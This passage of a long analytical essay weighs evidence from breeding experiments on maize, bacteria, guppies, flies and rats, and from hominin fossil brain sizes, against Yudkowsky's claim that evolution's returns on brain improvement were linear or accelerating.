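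The low lines could not fall much further. Oil content can't go below zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* suggests that the low-protein line had reached the minimum a seed needs to stay viable. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* adds that when the breeders reversed selection in the low lines after 48 generations, both responded rapidly, so they hadn't run out of variation.

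The number of genes involved helps to explain this. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that geneticists who crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines found at least 50 regions of the genome that contributed to the difference, each responsible for no more than 2 per cent of it. New mutations may also have contributed. They are the best explanation for a similar result in *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*, in which flour beetle pupae kept getting heavier through 130 generations of selection with only a small loss of genetic variance.

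Experiments on bacteria can run for far more generations. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh medium with a little glucose, and the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations so that they can thaw ancestors and make them compete with their descendants. Fitness, written $w$, is the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by that of their competitor in the same flask.

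Lenski keeps the conditions constant, but $S$ can still vary. The trait here is reproductive success, and bacteria inherit nearly all of it, so the response in each generation roughly equals $S$. A plot of fitness against accumulated $S$ would therefore be straight whatever the results. The number of generations spent in an unchanging environment is a more informative measure of input.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 how average fitness had changed over 50,000 generations. They compared a curve with a ceiling, $w = 1 + 0.7007\,t/(t + 4431)$, with a power law that has none:

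$$w = (0.00515\,t + 1)^{0.0950}$$

The power law fitted better than curves with a ceiling, which kept underestimating the later gains when fitted only to the early data. Both kinds of curve flatten a great deal. On the power law, fitness rises by 0.46 in the first 10,000 generations, by 0.10 in the next 10,000, and by 0.03 between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Late in the experiment, each doubling of the number of generations multiplies fitness by only about 1.07. Returns per generation therefore diminish steeply, but there is no sign of them reaching zero.

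Lenski, Wiser and colleagues tested the power law on data it had not been fitted to in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations, leaving out the other three because the standard test no longer worked on them. Fitness rose by 5.1 per cent between generations 40,000 and 60,000. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent, and the curve with a ceiling 1.3 per cent. Fitness rose slightly more in the second half of that period than in the first, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

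Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, repeated the comparison using the difference in growth over a whole daily cycle instead of the ratio, and the power law still did better. Its advantage is modest, since on the ratio scale it accounts for 70.1 per cent of the variation in the individual measurements, against 68.2 per cent for the curve with a ceiling. Fink and Manhart also show that fitness can in principle level off on one of these scales and keep rising on the other.

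A model by Wiser and his co-authors produces the power law from diminishing-returns epistasis and competition between lineages that carry different helpful mutations. The slowdown alone is weak evidence for that explanation. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) finds that models in which mutations don't interact can produce much the same fitness curve. Even without interactions, gains will shrink if the most beneficial mutations tend to spread early.

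One of the populations, Ara+1, is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the epistasis account. It was the least fit of the nine at generation 40,000, so under that account its useful mutations should have had the largest effects. But it improved the least over the next 20,000 generations, by 2.5 per cent, while the others gained between 3.7 and 7.6 per cent. Lenski and colleagues conclude that it had become stuck in a region with fewer useful mutations within reach. Three other populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times the original one, and they were the fittest of the nine. Typical differences between the populations are only about 5 per cent, so the hundredfold increase in mutation rate had raised fitness rather little.

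Wiser (2015) found the same kind of power law in Avida, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. He suggests that it may be a general feature of evolving systems. Power laws also appear in machine learning. Even for a bacterium, fitness does not measure all-round quality. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone.

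### Brain size and learning

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain weight relative to body length. Weighing a brain means killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches first, then bred from the offspring of the pairs with the largest or smallest relative brain size. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes three replicates, each starting with 75 pairs and split into a large-brained and a small-brained line. After the first round, the researchers bred from the offspring of the 30 pairs with the largest relative brain size and the 30 with the smallest.

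The lines separated fast. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9 per cent difference in relative brain size after two generations. *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports 13.8 per cent among third-generation males, close to what a constant gain per generation would predict. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation and about 12.5 per cent in the fifth. That could be a plateau, but the figures come from different samples of fish, and a difference of about one percentage point between samples is weak evidence.

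The increase in brain size does not by itself show that the fish became cleverer. Large-brained females did better in a learning task, and large-brained males were faster to learn the way through a maze to a female. Healy and Rowe objected to treating these results as proof that larger brains mean better learning, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended that interpretation. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) also linked large brains to a more proactive personality. A bolder fish may get more practice at a task, or start it sooner, without being better at learning.

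The large-brained fish grew smaller guts and produced fewer young. This fits the trade-off between brains and other energy-hungry tissues that *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* discusses. In that study, brain size affected survival among predators only in females. So the net benefit of a large brain differed between the sexes of one species, even in the same environment.

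The longest experiment on learning itself used fruit flies. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour learning. The flies first encountered orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. Several hours later they encountered both flavours without quinine, and selection favoured flies that still avoided laying eggs on the flavour that had been bitter. Within 20 generations, the selected lines had become markedly better at this.

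Kawecki (2010), in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, reports that the improvement carried over to another learning task in at least one set of lines. Kawecki and Mery (2006), in *Genetically idiosyncratic responses of Drosophila melanogaster populations to selection*, crossed five of the replicate lines with one another and found that they had reached better learning by different genetic routes. That suggests there were several ways to improve, which makes a long response to selection more plausible.

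The fast learners survived less well than ordinary flies. In a test of survival among young flies, about half of the fast learners lived, against 80 per cent of ordinary flies, and those that reached adulthood had lives about 15 per cent shorter (The New York Times, 2008). Conversely, *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies selected for long life learned almost 40 per cent worse when young. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* suggests that such trade-offs are one reason why wild flies have not used up their potential for better learning. Natural selection favours the flies that leave the most offspring, and these may be slightly forgetful.

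Parasitic wasps also responded well. In *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection*, only females that remembered which colour went with a host founded the next generation, and all four selected lines improved within ten generations while their controls showed no consistent change. But selection for learning doesn't always work. In a recent fruit-fly paper, *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory…*, the flies changed in how they climbed instead. Failures are harder to publish than successes, so the literature probably makes learning look more responsive to selection than it is.

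### Tryon's rats and the problem of general ability

The most famous experiment of this kind is also the best warning that breeders may not be selecting the trait they intend. In 1924 Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, published the first attempt to breed rats for maze learning. His student Robert Tryon then ran the first long-term version (both are described in *Tolman and Tryon*, Innis 1992). Tryon counted the wrong turns that rats made in a maze with 17 choice points. He mated the rats that made the fewest errors with one another, and did the same with those that made the most. After seven generations, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped.

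The overview *Tryon's Rat Experiment* gives good reasons to doubt that experimenters' expectations account for the difference between Tryon's lines. Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode had shown in a well-known 1963 study that expectations can affect results. They gave students ordinary rats, told them at random that the animals were bright or dull, and found that the supposedly bright ones did better. But that effect was much smaller than the difference between Tryon's lines, Tryon's maze recorded errors automatically, and there is no obvious way for an effect of expectation to build up over generations.

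It is much less clear that the bright rats were more intelligent. The same overview concludes that the gains were specific to mazes and did not extend to general intelligence. Gizmodo describes a later study that attributed the difference to the dull rats' low motivation for the task. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* notes that a rat could get through Tryon's maze by memorising a sequence of turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats. Tolman later tested whether descendants of both lines would take a new shortcut to food, and roughly equal numbers of bright and dull rats did.

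Tryon's result is also weak evidence about the shape of returns. When two lines' scores no longer overlap, it is clear which line does better, but the size of the gap depends on the maze. In a similar breeding project, where guessing produced an average of six errors per run, the dull rats of later generations never did better than guessing. Once a line has fallen to that level, its ability can keep declining without the scores showing it.

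### How long an experiment on learning would have to run

The length of these experiments matters because a breeding curve can take a long time to bend. Consider again a line with an effective size of 60, in which chance loss alone reduces heritable variation. After four generations, about the length of the guppy experiment, 97 per cent of the variation would remain. The figure would be 92 per cent after ten generations, about 66 per cent after 50 and about 43 per cent after 100. Gains in a line heading for a definite limit would therefore look steady for as long as most of the cognitive experiments lasted.

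Other causes, most obviously reduced survival or fertility, could slow the gains sooner. In principle, the 51 generations of fruit flies were enough to reveal a sizeable slowdown. But equal differences in a score for avoiding one flavour of jelly don't represent equal differences in learning ability, and Kawecki and his colleagues established only that selected flies learn better than unselected ones. Plotting a returns curve would require repeated measurements of the gain per unit of selection, on a scale that still works for the improved flies.

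Responses to selection don't generally die away after a few generations, as the maize and the beetles show. But selection under constant conditions doesn't guarantee a steady pace, because the bacteria's improvement slowed enormously under some of the most constant conditions anyone has arranged. Yudkowsky's claim requires that brains responded to selection more like high-protein maize than like *E. coli*, for far longer than a hundred generations, and no breeding experiment on cognition has yet shown which they resemble. A decent test would be feasible, because 200 generations of fruit flies would take about eight years at roughly two weeks per generation.

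## The growth of the human brain in the fossil record

Fossil skulls cover more than 100,000 generations of hominins (members of the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line), while the longest breeding experiment on learning covered 51 generations of flies. But there is no record of how strong selection on hominins was, so fossils can only show how brains changed over time. They also preserve little about a brain apart from its size. Even so, they are the main evidence for the first half of Yudkowsky's claim, that brains on the human line improved at a steady or accelerating pace.

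### Measuring and dating a braincase

The volume inside a skull, called the endocranial volume, is a close guide to the size of the brain it held. Researchers used to cast the cavity and measure how much water the cast displaced. Now they more often scan the skull and measure the volume digitally. Most fossil skulls are incomplete, so both methods usually involve some reconstruction. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, mention a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 cm³ by water displacement and 959 cm³ by scanning. They think a skull's condition generally causes more error than the choice of method.

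The fossils' dates are uncertain too. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) gives the usual standard error of a hominin fossil's age as 5 to 8 per cent, or about 100,000 years for a skull from the middle of the record.

Tattersall and his co-authors give these averages, for comparison with 405 cm³ in living chimpanzees:

| Species | Approximate age (years) | Average volume (cm³) | Skulls |
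|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* (Turkana, Kenya) | 1.6–1.5 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 175,000–40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Pleistocene | tens of thousands | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | – | 1,330 | over 500 |

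For brain volume, these averages support Yudkowsky's point that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *H. erectus*. *H. ergaster*, which many researchers call early African *H. erectus*, had a brain 85 per cent larger than that of *A. afarensis*, which had lived a little under two million years earlier. About a million and a half years after *H. ergaster*, the *H. sapiens* of the late Pleistocene, which ended 11,700 years ago, had brains another 82 per cent larger.

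Four skulls per species are very few, though, and it is uncertain which of these species were our ancestors.

### A constant percentage or a constant volume

Gingerich avoided averaging by species. He combined 14 earlier studies, took the median estimate of volume and age for each skull, and ended up with 233 specimens covering 3.19 million years. He left out children, the large-toothed australopiths (*Paranthropus* and its relatives), which he regards as a separate branch, and two small-brained late species. He then fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of volume:

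$$\ln V = 7.253 - 0.416\,T$$

Here $V$ is volume in cm³ and $T$ is age in millions of years. The slope of 0.416 means that brain volume grew by about 52 per cent per million years, doubling about every 1.7 million years.

Gingerich uses logarithms because he considers proportional differences between brains more important than absolute ones. A straight line on a logarithmic scale curves upwards when plotted in cubic centimetres, because each million years adds 52 per cent to a larger brain. His line gives 405 cm³ at three million years ago, 615 at two million, 932 at one million and 1,412 at the present, so the gains in successive million-year periods are 209, 317 and 480 cm³. Someone who prefers cubic centimetres could describe the same growth as accelerating.

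In the preprint *In Rift Valley settings with a feedback loop, assortative mating for versatility*, the neurobiologist William Calvin reports that the brain enlarged at a constant 460 cm³ per million years, beginning about 2.3 million years ago. A constant gain in volume is a slowing gain in percentage terms. Growth had seemed to triple in speed over the last 200,000 years, but this acceleration disappeared when he removed the fossils he judged not to be ancestors of modern humans. By his account, Asian *H. erectus* lagged half a million years behind the ancestral trend, and Neanderthals lagged somewhat less.

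The following table compares the two patterns, with Calvin's rate drawn so that it ends at the same volume as Gingerich's line.

| | Gingerich's line | 460 cm³ per million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million years ago | 615 cm³ | 492 cm³ |
| 1 million years ago | 932 cm³ | 952 cm³ |
| Present | 1,412 cm³ | 1,412 cm³ |
| Gain in the earlier million years | 317 cm³ (52%) | 460 cm³ (93%) |
| Gain in the later million years | 480 cm³ (52%) | 460 cm³ (48%) |

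Throughout the last 1.5 million years, the two curves stay within 40 cm³ of each other. The two measurements of the Ngawi skull differ by more than twice that, and living people differ by far more. It would therefore be very hard to tell from skulls of this period whether brains grew by a constant percentage or by a constant volume. It would be easier to tell from older skulls, but it is harder to know which of those skulls belonged to our ancestors.

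Calvin's result also depends heavily on which fossils he counts as ancestors. Specialists disagree about this, and a researcher who knows which skulls lie off the trend can easily find reasons to exclude them. Calvin may still be right to exclude some, since a side branch can distort the curve for the main line. But his constant rate would be stronger evidence if someone had worked out the family tree without looking at brain sizes.

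### Stops, starts and time bins

A straight line fitted across three million years hides any pauses in growth. To look for them, Gingerich sorted the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, roughly the precision of their dates, and smoothed the averages of neighbouring bins. He then measured how the difference between two points depended on the time between them. Under steady growth, the difference is proportional to the time. In a random walk, where steps up and down are equally likely, it grows only with the square root of the time. Under stasis, it hardly grows at all.

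He found four phases. Brain size was roughly static from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, was static again until 0.7 million, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. The boundaries between phases are blurred, and the evidence for the first static phase overlaps with the evidence for the growth that followed it. How each phase is described also depends on the width of the bins.

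| Width of bins | 3.2–2.0 million years ago | 2.0–1.5 million | 1.5–0.7 million | 0.7 million–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | stasis | random change | stasis | random change |
| 100,000 years | stasis | growth | stasis | growth |
| 200,000 years | random change | growth | random change | growth |

When the skulls are not grouped into time bins, the analysis finds mostly stasis. Differences between individual skulls obscure a trend, and wide bins average them out while narrow bins preserve them. The breaks at about 2.0, 1.5 and 0.7 million years ago appear in most versions of the analysis, so the alternation between slower and faster growth is more believable than the label on any single phase.

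Shultz and Maslin (2013), in *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses*, also describe a large step about 1.9 million years ago and a later one about 100,000 years ago, on top of a gradual trend. They link the earlier step to a period when deep lakes repeatedly filled and dried up along the East African Rift. Gingerich compared his phases with the records of climate, animal life and hominin behaviour, and found no simple explanation for the changes in pace.

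### Why brains could have changed much faster

Gingerich also measured the speed of change in standard deviations per generation. For human brains, one standard deviation is about 10 per cent of the volume, and he assumes 25 years per generation. His fitted line rises by 13.3 standard deviations in 127,600 generations, a long-term rate of about 0.0001 per generation (he gives 0.00011). He also estimated the typical change from one generation to the next by extrapolating from pairs of fossils separated by different lengths of time. This estimate is 0.15 standard deviations, which is more than a thousand times the long-term rate and almost exactly the median of 814 rates from field studies of living species.

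If every generation had changed by 0.15 standard deviations in the same direction, the whole increase would have taken 87 generations, or about 2,200 years. Nearly all of the short-term change must therefore have cancelled out.

Random reversals would not have cancelled enough of it. A random walk with steps of that size would typically end up about 54 standard deviations (0.15 × √127,600) from where it started, four times as far as brain size actually moved. Something must have kept pulling brain size back. The obvious candidate is stabilising selection, in which individuals near the current average leave the most offspring. Brains use a lot of energy, so the disadvantages of a larger one can easily outweigh the benefits.

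The argument depends on the figure of 0.15, which nobody observed directly. Two skulls of similar age differ because of both individual variation and errors in measurement and dating, and these differences can look like fast evolution. When Gingerich put the skulls into 100,000-year bins, his estimate fell to 0.009, and smoothing reduced it to 0.003. A random walk with steps of 0.009 would typically cover only about 3 standard deviations. On that estimate, the actual increase of 13.3 standard deviations requires a persistent push towards larger brains, and there is no longer a case for a strong pull backwards.

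Even the lowest of these estimates is about 30 times the long-term rate. So brains could probably have grown much faster than they did on average, and the number of generations is a poor measure of how much selection for larger brains took place.

Du, Zipkin and colleagues, in *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, approached the same question from the opposite direction, by calculating how fast brains should have grown under constant selection. They used the formula

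$$\text{growth factor} = (1 + e\beta)^t$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of selection, $e$ is how readily the trait responds, and $t$ is the number of generations. They took 0.28 for $\beta$, the median from studies that measured selection on several traits at once, and 0.00006 for $e$, from data on modern humans. Over 300,000 years, or 11,110 generations, brains should then grow by a factor of 1.2. Growth within the fossil lineages was slower than this in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Du and his colleagues conclude that bouts of selection for larger brains alternated with pauses too short for the fossil record to reveal.

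### Growth within species or between them

Du and his colleagues included side branches in their analysis. George Washington University's *Brain size of human ancestors evolved gradually over 3 million years* gives the sample as 94 specimens from 13 species. The specimens date from 3.2 million to 500,000 years ago. Gradual growth in the logarithm of brain volume fit the data better than five alternatives, including stasis and a sudden jump between two static levels.

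The average brain size of a whole group can rise without any species evolving a larger brain, if small-brained species die out or large-brained ones appear. The extinction of the large-toothed australopiths, for example, raised the average. Du and his colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the total increase to growth within lineages if they recognise few species, but only 64 per cent if they recognise more. The share depends on classification because one researcher may classify a series of skulls as a single species whose brain grew, while another may classify it as several species with brains of different sizes.

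Tattersall and his co-authors recognise many species and emphasise stasis. They argue that most increases in brain size, perhaps all, coincided with the arrival of a new species. They see no consistent increase in East African skulls between about two million and 900,000 years ago, and if anything the later adults had smaller brains. Average brain volume then jumped when *H. heidelbergensis* appeared about 600,000 years ago. The main exception is Java, where the average for *H. erectus* rises from 917 cm³ at the oldest well-sampled site to 986 at a later one and 1,148 at the latest, though even this trend weakens if the latest skulls belong to a separate species.

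Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (2024). They found that brains grew over time within species, with no separate trend between species once the model took account of body mass. They analysed 285 skulls and repeated each calculation 1,000 times with different plausible family trees, dates, body masses and species assignments. The result held when they merged some of the disputed species, which makes it harder to dismiss as a product of how the fossils are classified, but many species still have poor dates and small samples.

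If brains grew within species, ordinary selection among individuals could have caused the growth. Tattersall and his co-authors think competition between species is a more plausible cause. In that case the number of generations is an even worse measure of the optimisation applied, since one species might outcompete another only once in many thousands of generations.

### Whether percentage growth sped up

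Püschel and his colleagues also found that brain size increased faster in more recent species. It hardly changed in *Australopithecus africanus* but grew quickly in *H. heidelbergensis*, *H. sapiens* and especially the Neanderthals. Because the analysis uses logarithms of volume, this means the percentage growth rate itself rose, which is stronger acceleration than Gingerich's constant percentage rate would produce.

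The evidence that the pace of growth rose smoothly is weaker. A model with a smoothly rising pace fit the data worse than one that gave each species its own pace (−888 against −939, where lower is better). Later species mostly had faster growth, but a handful of species can show that pattern without any general law of acceleration.

Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, tested for acceleration with nine hominin species. They calculated the brain size expected for a primate of each species' body mass, then modelled how far actual brain size departed from it. They compared the models by AICc, a score that falls with closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

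| Model of departures from the expected brain size | AICc |
|---|---|
| Growth that accelerates | −23.38 |
| Change that accelerates, with no trend up or down | −21.93 |
| Growth at a steady pace | −17.56 |
| Random walk | −14.58 |

The best model scored only 1.45 points better than the runner-up, or about two to one in its favour. But both models include acceleration, and accelerating growth scored 5.8 points better than steady growth, or about 18 to 1. That would be fairly strong evidence if the data were sound, but the curves were fitted to only nine species averages. A reviewer of Miller and colleagues' paper pointed out that brain volumes and body masses are notoriously variable in fossil hominins, and asked why Neanderthals were the only species included from outside Africa.

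The correction for body mass accounts for a good deal of the acceleration. Neuroscience News' *Why Human Body Size Leaped 2 Million Years Ago* describes an analysis of 386 fossils in which hominin bodies grew gradually at first and then leapt in size between 2.5 and 2 million years ago. Much of the early growth in brains went with growth in bodies, so it adds little to relative brain size. The figures that Miller and his colleagues used illustrate this:

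| Species | Female body mass | Brain volume | Excess over the expected volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H. habilis* | 32 kg | 609 cm³ | 98% |
| *H. erectus* | 57 kg | 969 cm³ | 121% |
| *H. sapiens* | 57 kg | 1,478 cm³ | 238% |

Between *H. habilis* and *H. erectus*, brain volume rose by 59 per cent, but volume relative to that expected for body mass rose by only 11 per cent. Between *H. erectus* and *H. sapiens*, both rose by 53 per cent. Growth therefore looks fairly even in absolute volume but strongly accelerating after correction for body mass. This difference depends on only two body-mass estimates for *H. habilis* and four for *H. erectus*. Püschel and his colleagues also lacked body masses for 184 of their 285 skulls, so they assigned each of these a value from the range for its species.

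Absolute brain mass seems to predict performance in living primates better than relative brain size does, so the curve uncorrected for body size is probably the better guide to ability. It shows roughly constant percentage growth with long pauses. Yudkowsky's "linear or accelerating" fairly describes volume in cubic centimetres. In percentages, the case for acceleration is decent for relative brain size and weak for absolute size.

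### Small-brained relatives and recent shrinkage

Some late hominins had brains no larger than those of australopiths. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of 465 to 560 cm³. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores about 100,000 years ago, and its only measured skull held a brain of 426 cm³. Tattersall and his co-authors doubt that either species belongs in the genus *Homo*, and suggest that both came from lineages whose brains had always been small relative to their bodies.

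Gingerich excluded these two species because their brain volumes are so unlike those of the lineage leading to modern humans. That is reasonable if the aim is to trace our own ancestors, but it means choosing specimens partly by the trait under study. Püschel and his colleagues checked whether the two species followed a different pattern from the rest, and their conclusions did not change. Selection did not enlarge brains in every hominin population. The lineage we trace, our own, is one of those in which brains grew most, so its record probably overstates what selection typically achieved.

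Researchers also dispute whether human brains have recently shrunk. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated a reduction to roughly the last 3,000 to 5,000 years. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed part of the data in 2022, found no reduction, and concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years. They objected that most of the recent skulls were modern and very few were between 5,000 and 1,000 years old, so they averaged the data within 100-year bins to keep the modern skulls from dominating.

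DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that this gives one odd skull from a poorly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They added skulls from the thinly covered period and removed a historical collection that their critics had questioned. In the revised data, 136 *H. sapiens* skulls from the Pleistocene average 1,458 cm³, compared with 1,304 for their modern sample and 1,349 for a larger global sample that other researchers had compiled. They also list 19 studies, published over about 90 years, that report decreases averaging 8.5 per cent.

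There is fairly good evidence that modern human brains are smaller than Pleistocene ones, because the difference appears in separate collections and doesn't depend on how researchers group skulls from the last few thousand years. The date of the change is much less certain. A comparison of skulls from before and after 3,000 years ago would show a difference even if most of the shrinkage had happened 8,000 years ago. Bodies also became smaller over this period, which may explain part of the reduction in brain size.

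DeSilva and his colleagues put the decrease at about one standard deviation in the last 10,000 years, or around 0.0025 standard deviations per generation. That is some 24 times the average rate at which brains had grown. The decrease is an example of the reversals that Gingerich's rates imply. Both sides agree that *H. sapiens* brains showed no trend during the Pleistocene, which is hard to reconcile with Püschel and his colleagues' finding that our species was among those whose brains grew fast.

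### Stone tools and the ability of extinct primates

Stone tools provide evidence of ability that doesn't depend on skulls. Australopiths were making simple ones before about 2.8 million years ago, according to Tattersall and his colleagues, who consider this beyond the abilities of living great apes. Yet australopith brains did not grow noticeably afterwards. Handaxes, which are larger tools shaped to a plan, appeared between 1.78 and 1.6 million years ago. For about a million years afterwards, toolmakers refined their handaxes but left very little evidence of other new ideas.

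Innovation then sped up. Throwing spears, stone points fixed to handles, built shelters and new ways of making stone tools all appeared during the time of *H. heidelbergensis*, between about 600,000 and 200,000 years ago. Tattersall and his co-authors date symbolic thought, in which people combine mental symbols to imagine how things might be, to around 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier.

Parts of this history match the changes in brain size fairly well. Handaxes appeared during Gingerich's first phase of growth, the long period without much innovation overlaps with his second phase of stasis, and the later inventions fall within his second phase of growth. The earliest tools don't fit, because they came hundreds of thousands of years before brains began to grow. Bernard Wood, one of Du's co-authors, told George Washington University that there was "no clear link between brain size and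 behavior".

Tools are an uneven measure of ability. Wood and hide rot, so older inventions are more likely to have vanished, which exaggerates the late acceleration in toolmaking. People also learn techniques from one another, so a tradition can improve while brains stay the same. And there is no obvious unit for judging whether the step from a flake to a handaxe was larger than the step from a handaxe to a spear.

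Attempts to score the intelligence of extinct primates don't avoid the problem, because they rely largely on the skulls. The 1999 formula of Beran, Gibson and Rumbaugh adds 0.05 points per cubic centimetre of brain volume. Applied to Gingerich's line, it gives gains of about 10, 16 and 24 points in successive million-year periods, which looks like accelerating intelligence. If ability rose with the logarithm of volume instead, the three gains would be equal.

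Studies of living animals can't easily show which conversion is right, because no living primate has a typical brain size between that of great apes and that of humans. Most hominin brain growth happened within that range.

The recent shrinkage of the brain shows how wrong such a formula can be. On Tattersall and his co-authors' averages, it implies that people have lost about 8 points since the late Pleistocene, a third of the gain of the previous million years, even though they invented farming and writing in that time. Tattersall and his co-authors suggest that symbolic thought gets better results from less brain tissue, so large brains became an unnecessary burden. That is speculative, but if brain organisation changed what a given volume could do, brains of equal volume from different dates may not have had equal ability.

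## How strong and how constant selection on human brains was

Brains in the human lineage grew at a roughly constant percentage rate over three million years, with long pauses. To infer a returns curve from that history, we need to know how strongly selection favoured better brains in each period. Yudkowsky has given two different answers to that question.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post of November 2008, he wrote that natural selection had continued at a constant rate during hominin evolution. He attributed humanity's lead over chimpanzees to a "cascade", a chain of improvements in which each one brings the next within reach, and said that humans "fell up the stairs". His guess, which he called unoriginal, was that modelling other individuals led to better self-modelling, then to language, then to politics, and finally to a preference for witty mates. He said that the order of events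 is hard to tell from fossils.

In this chain, he says that politics "increased the selection pressure for outwitting", which is awkward for his argument. Total selection could have stayed constant while more of it favoured problem-solving, but only selection for problem-solving counts here.

By 2013 Yudkowsky accepted this. He wrote that two scorpions may compete over who has the better armour, but two humans are much more likely to compete over who has the better brain. The more hominins did with their brains, the more their competition would have depended on thinking. He considered it almost certain that selection had shifted towards brains, though when he announced the paper he said only that pressures were "probably increasing". He concluded that strictly linear returns combined with rising selection pressure could easily produce the apparent acceleration in brain size.

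### How large an increase would matter

Yudkowsky's 2013 argument starts from the intervals between fossils, with illustrative figures of 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *H. erectus* to *H. sapiens*. If the two steps added equal amounts of ability but the second needed ten times as much selection, the second would have taken 32 million years at constant selection pressure. For it to take only 1.8 million, the average pressure would need to have been about 18 times as strong as in the first step.

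Whether 18 is a lot depends on where the pressure started. The selection differential, the breeder's measure from the experiments above, can be written as

$$S = r\,\sigma_w\,\sigma_z$$

where $r$ is the correlation between ability and the number of surviving offspring, $\sigma_w$ is the spread in relative numbers of offspring, and $\sigma_z$ is the spread in ability. If only $r$ changes, a rise from 0.01 to 0.18 is enough. Even then, ability would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in numbers of offspring, leaving the rest to disease, accidents and everything else. That doesn't seem far-fetched for a species that lives by its wits.

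Yudkowsky also considers a thousandfold increase, which is much harder to achieve. A correlation can't exceed one, so if the spreads stayed the same, $r$ would have had to start below 0.001. But $r$ may well have started near zero if the costs of a larger brain cancelled most of the benefits.

Far less than this would change the conclusion about brain volume. Over the last three million years, volume on Gingerich's fitted line grew by 209 cm³ in the first million years and by 480 cm³ in the third, 2.3 times as much, although the percentage growth was the same in both.

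| Pressure in the third million years, relative to the first | Returns in cm³ | Returns in percentage growth |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | accelerating | linear |
| 2.3 times as strong | linear | diminishing |
| 10 times as strong | diminishing | diminishing |

So if selection on brains intensified at all between these periods, the returns, measured as percentage growth, diminished. Yudkowsky's concession weakens his argument more than he acknowledges, and he needs other arguments to rule out diminishing returns.

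He anticipates the complaint that he has picked three names from the fossil record without showing that the steps between them were equal. He replies that throat shapes, preserved tools and campfires "just sort of look linear", or a little better than linear, but admits that this is hand-waving. Toolmakers spent about a million years refining the handaxe without much other innovation, which doesn't look linear.

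### The missing rival

Yudkowsky expects that if selection had met strongly diminishing returns, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. For example, full grammar should have been much harder to evolve than protolanguage, which has words but little structure, so chimpanzees should have reached protolanguage in the long time hominins needed for grammar. None of the millions of poisonous species has taken over the "poison niche" with far better poisons than its nearest competitor, whereas humans are far ahead of every other species in intelligence.

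This argument assumes that chimpanzees were under comparable pressure to become cleverer. A species that gets little benefit from words won't evolve them, however easy the first steps are. In a comment on the 2008 debate, Phil Goetz suggested that conditions might have favoured intelligence only temporarily. In that case, humans could have become cleverer than chimpanzees because selection for intelligence was unusually strong in humans, whether returns were slowing, steady or accelerating.

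Modern humans also had close rivals. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and survived until about 40,000 years ago. *The Columbian Exchange as a source of adaptive introgression in human populations* cites evidence that modern humans acquired useful gene variants from Neanderthals and from Denisovans, another extinct group. Populations similar enough to interbreed look rather like the "nearly even competitors" that Yudkowsky expected under diminishing returns.

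We can't infer much from the Neanderthals' extinction about how far behind us they were. Two populations that depend on the same land and prey can't always coexist, and a small advantage, larger numbers or luck can decide which survives. Poisonous species are different, since a snake can stay poisonous without driving out a poisonous frog. Neanderthals probably inherited much of their brain size from ancestors they shared with us, so their large brains don't prove that species that fall behind catch up. The absence of a rival today is weak evidence against diminishing returns, and it would be stronger if we knew that other apes had been under similar selection pressure.

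### Mutations that wait for one another

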